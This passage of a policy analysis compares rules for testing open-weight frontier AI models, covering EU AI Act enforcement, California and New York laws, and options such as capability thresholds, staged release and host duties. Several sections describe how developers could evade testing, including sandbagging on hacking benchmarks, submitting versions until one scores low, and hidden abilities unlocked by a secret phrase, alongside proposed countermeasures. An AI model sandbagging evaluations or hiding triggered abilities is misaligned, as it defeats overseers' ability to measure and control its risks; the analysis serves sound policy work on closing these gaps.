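The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 24 August the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, and those whose models pose systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even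 recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall of an open-weight model could only stop European companies from offering it.

By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). None of these accounts mentions a fine or a recall. Critics had also faulted the pace and resourcing of the Commission's enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). An open letter from three civil society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about their own computing power and test results, which the EU has limited means of checking.

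### California and New York

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Its definitions and duties contain no exemption for open weights. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available to others for modification or copying, so publishing the weights counts as deployment.

Any developer of such a model must publish a basic report before or at release. If the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators, and it must publish and follow a safety framework. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

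California's definition excludes information from a model if people can find it in a similar form elsewhere, unless the other source is also a general AI model. A developer therefore can't dismiss its model's advice on weapons just because a Chinese open-weight model gives the same advice. This rule is stricter than the marginal-risk comparison that OpenAI and Thinking Machines used.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and places the heaviest duties on large developers, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version follows California on which models it covers, so how a model is released shouldn't matter in New York either. The state's Department of Financial Services can make further rules and enforce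 them (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). The act caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Illinois has passed a similar law, and all three states rely on disclosure, safety frameworks and incident reports (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to manage their risks while letting officials check their claims, and argues that the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models. Congress could also override the states. A bipartisan draft House bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks but bar states from regulating model development for three years (Law360, *Draft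 House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computation, so a fixed compute threshold misses a growing number of capable models. California requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027, but the department can only recommend changes.

### A capability threshold for every release

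A threshold based on test scores avoids that problem. In August, the White House reportedly planned one that would bring open models into the framework once they reached frontier capability. PYMNTS noted this could narrow a gap that had begun to matter to banks and merchants choosing between AI suppliers.

The developer would supply the model and officials would test it. Based on a rough estimate from CAISI's budget, each evaluation would cost the government less than $440,000, though testing open weights properly would cost more because of the extra fine-tuning. The developer would lose up to a month.

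This design removes the incentive behind leakage, because publishing a model saves nothing if open models face the same test and the same pressure as closed ones. The hypothetical chip company that gave up $50 million to avoid a $150 million test would now keep its model closed. A developer that would have published anyway would still do so, but officials would see its model first, which closes the coverage gap. Neither benefit extends to Chinese models or to models below the threshold.

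A developer near the threshold could avoid it by training its model to do badly on hacking tests, a practice known as sandbagging. A classified benchmark makes it harder to land just below the threshold, but the June order lets developers ask whether an unfinished model qualifies, so a company could submit versions until one scored low enough. Officials could limit the number of attempts or judge the model by the highest score of any version. They could also fine-tune the model on a few hacking tasks, which would probably restore an ability that the developer had only taught it to hide.

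A developer might also release a model that scores just under the threshold and improve it later. If the threshold is 60 points, for example, the developer could release a model that scores 58 and a month later publish a small add-on that raises the score to 63. The European Commission partly prevents this by treating everything a developer does after the main training run as work on the same model. That rule doesn't stop an unrelated company from publishing the add-on, so testers should apply the threshold to the score a model reaches after realistic fine-tuning.

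The threshold can also be fixed or move with the best models. A moving threshold covers only a few companies, but a model no longer needs testing once closed models have overtaken it, even if it is as dangerous as before. A fixed threshold continues to cover models at a known level of danger, including ever smaller and cheaper ones, and would eventually apply to many developers who can't afford a long test. Officials could raise a fixed threshold when defences improve enough to justify it, rather than whenever a stronger model appears.

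### Closed access before publication

Under staged release, a developer offers a model through its own service before publishing the weights. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3, and Meta published Muse Spark Open about two months after announcing it. Most of the work falls to the developer. It can earn money from hosted access while it waits, so the delay may cost a large company little, but a startup that depends on being first with an open release could lose much of the attention it needs.

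The closed stage lets testers examine a model while the developer can still withdraw it. It could also bring the model under the existing American framework, which covers closed models, if officials judged each model by how it was first released. That would end both leakage and the coverage gap for covered models without a separate rule for open weights.

Developers could reduce the closed-access stage to a formality. Moonshot planned at most eleven days of closed access for Kimi K3, and the way it hosted the model limited the official tests. A useful rule would set a minimum period and require developers to give testers the weights, or at least access to supervised fine-tuning. It would also require the weight file's hash to be recorded, so that the developer couldn't publish a different version from the one it submitted.

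Giving partners early access to a model's weights risks a leak. In 2023 Meta gave the first Llama weights only to approved researchers, and someone posted them publicly within about a week. Hosted access would avoid this, although defenders with confidential data might be unable to use it.

Ordinary use during the closed stage is also weak evidence about what will happen after the weights are released. If no customer misuses the model in two months, the reason may be screening and account bans, which both disappear on release.

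### The developer's own worst-case tests

Officials could instead ask each developer to test its model by fine-tuning it for harmful tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and to publish the results before releasing the weights. The developer would pay for the test, perhaps $1 million or more in computing if it matched the resources of the attacker OpenAI assumed, and much less if it only removed the model's refusals.

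Requiring companies to run their own worst-case tests on open models would narrow the coverage gap, but it would do little about leakage if open models otherwise remained exempt. Suppose the worst-case test cost the chip company $5 million. Publishing would then cost it $55 million in all, far less than the $150 million it would lose by keeping the model closed and taking the official test. The worst-case test would have to cost more than $100 million to change the company's decision.

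The obvious way to get around this rule is to run a weak attack. A company could use little training data, stop early, or compare its model only with whichever rival made it look safest. Self-assessment had the same weakness in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Developers should therefore publish their method and budget along with the scores, and let an outside tester repeat some of the tests.

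California law offers a partial template. Large developers must summarize their risk assessments by the time they release a model, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, the law allows for honest mistakes and lets companies redact material for reasons such as trade secrets or public safety. Some redaction is reasonable, because a full account of how to make a model more dangerous would help attackers, but every redaction makes the risk assessment harder to check.

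### Duties on companies that host or use open models

A rule for hosts and users could cover foreign models much as Europe's carbon border charge covers imports. An American cloud company that wanted to offer a powerful open model would first need evidence that someone had tested it. The foreign developer could refuse to cooperate, but it would risk losing American customers.

European law already does something similar. Suppose a Chinese developer releases a model only outside the EU, and a French company builds it into a product that it sells in Europe. The European Commission holds the Chinese developer responsible for the model, but if the developer has clearly barred its use in the EU, the French company takes over the developer's duties. A website that only stores the model file, such as Hugging Face, is not responsible, and the Commission treats the person who uploaded the file as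 the provider.

The cost would fall on many more companies than it would under a test of developers, including startups that depend on Chinese models. Hosts could share the cost. If the seven outside companies that offered Muse Spark Open on its first day had split a $440,000 test, each would have paid about $63,000. Anyone offering the same file could then rely on the result, which would also need to apply to ordinary derivatives.

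Applying the duty to American models as well would remove much of the benefit of publishing a model to escape a test, because most businesses use models through a host. The developer could still publish the file directly. For foreign models, the duty would close the coverage gap for lawful American use. It would do almost nothing about criminals, who could still download the model from a foreign site.

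A foreign developer could also submit a cautious version of a model for American hosts and publish a more dangerous one elsewhere, just as a steelmaker under the border charge can export steel from its clean plant and sell steel from its dirty plant in other markets. Even a small change, such as compressing a model, changes its hash, so an uploader could present a banned model as a new one. Officials would have to compare how models behave, which is slower and less certain than comparing files.

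### Government tests after publication

Officials can already test any open-weight model they can download. CAISI has done so with Chinese models, and *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* (Chang, 2026) reports that the EU was doing the same by October. The government pays for these tests, and the developer doesn't have to wait. Ten evaluations a year at $440,000 each would use $4.4 million, or 44% of the $10 million that CAISI received.

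This is the only one of these designs that covers every country's open models without anyone's cooperation. It measures the coverage gap but does not close it, and it does not reduce leakage because the developer still avoids the earlier test.

Developers have few ways to evade such a test because the testers have the same file as everyone else. A model could still have a hidden ability that appears only when someone enters a secret phrase, and a company could publish so many versions that officials test the wrong ones. The more likely failure is that the government stops publishing its results, as CAISI did.

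### Mandatory tests for all frontier models

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory tests. Congress would have to pass a law to require them, and an agency would have to run the tests or approve private testers. Democrats won both houses in November, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres, according to surveys cited by Uuk, but the president could veto a bill.

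If the law set a large enough penalty, companies could no longer decline the test while keeping their models closed. A company facing the hypothetical $150 million test would rather pay New York's maximum fine of $1 million for a single violation. A fine of 3% of annual revenue, the European maximum, would exceed $150 million for any company with revenue above $5 billion. The power to keep a model off the market would be a stronger threat, but courts might treat it as an unlawful restraint on publishing the weights. A law could avoid much of that problem by requiring a test and a published result without letting officials block the release.

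Mandatory testing would stop leakage between closed and open release in the United States and close the coverage gap for American models. It could cause a different kind of leakage if developers trained or released their models abroad. California's carbon cap caused similar leakage among firms that already owned plants in other states. Applying the law to every model offered to American customers, as the EU does for models offered in Europe, would help, but attackers could still download untested foreign weights.

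This is why Amodei wants the tests to be global. The EU is seeking an international agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and has backed an initiative by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for a body to monitor AI safety. Monitoring would be easier to agree on than compulsory testing, but neither would close the main gap unless China took part.

The testing agency's capacity is another limit. If a small office had to test every covered model before release, its backlog would delay them all. Developers could then reasonably complain that a 30-day test had in effect become a licence. Letting developers publish after a fixed deadline would prevent this, but an overloaded agency might then miss something dangerous.

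### One American open model under each rule

Suppose an American cloud company that earns $2 billion a year is ready to publish the weights of a model in December 2026. The model is as good at hacking as the best closed models of December 2025. The company trained it with 4 × 10²⁵ operations and has not tested it for biological risks.

GLM-5.3 is roughly as good at hacking as the closed models of January or February 2026, so attackers can already download a slightly better model. The table shows what each rule would add.

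| Rule | What the company must do | What officials learn before publication |
|---|---|---|
| August exemption | Nothing | Nothing |
| Threshold at the current frontier, or at the level of Mythos and GPT-5.6 | Nothing, because the model is too weak | At most a benchmark score, if the company asks for one |
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission, then evaluate the model and reduce its risks | That the model exists, and perhaps the company's results |
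| California and New York laws | Nothing, because the model is below 10²⁶ operations | Nothing |
| Staged release | Offer closed access first | What testers find in the time allowed |
| Published worst-case tests | Fine-tune the model for harm and report the results | The company's results |
| Duties on hosts | Supply a test result if it wants American hosts | That result, if hosts offer the model from the first day |
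| Government tests after publication | Nothing | Nothing |
| Mandatory tests of frontier models | Nothing, unless the law sets a lower, fixed threshold | Nothing, or the full test result |

In Europe, the company could argue that its model had fallen behind the most advanced ones, but its duties would continue while the Commission considered the argument.

Replacing the exemption with a frontier threshold would therefore leave this model untested. For hacking, that is reasonable, because the release would add little to what GLM-5.3 already offers. The unmeasured biological risk is a better reason for concern, because the American benchmark wouldn't detect it and a model can be a year behind in hacking without being as far behind in biology.

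A short screening test would deal with this at modest cost. The company could remove the model's refusals, fine-tune it briefly, and compare it in both fields with the best downloadable models. If it was clearly more capable in either field, or exceeded a fixed limit, officials would ask for the full test before publication.

The answer changes if the company shrinks the model until it runs on an ordinary gaming computer. Its hacking score might stay the same while its training computation fell below even the European threshold, and many more attackers could run it. A screening test would also miss that danger unless it compared the model with others that run on similar hardware.
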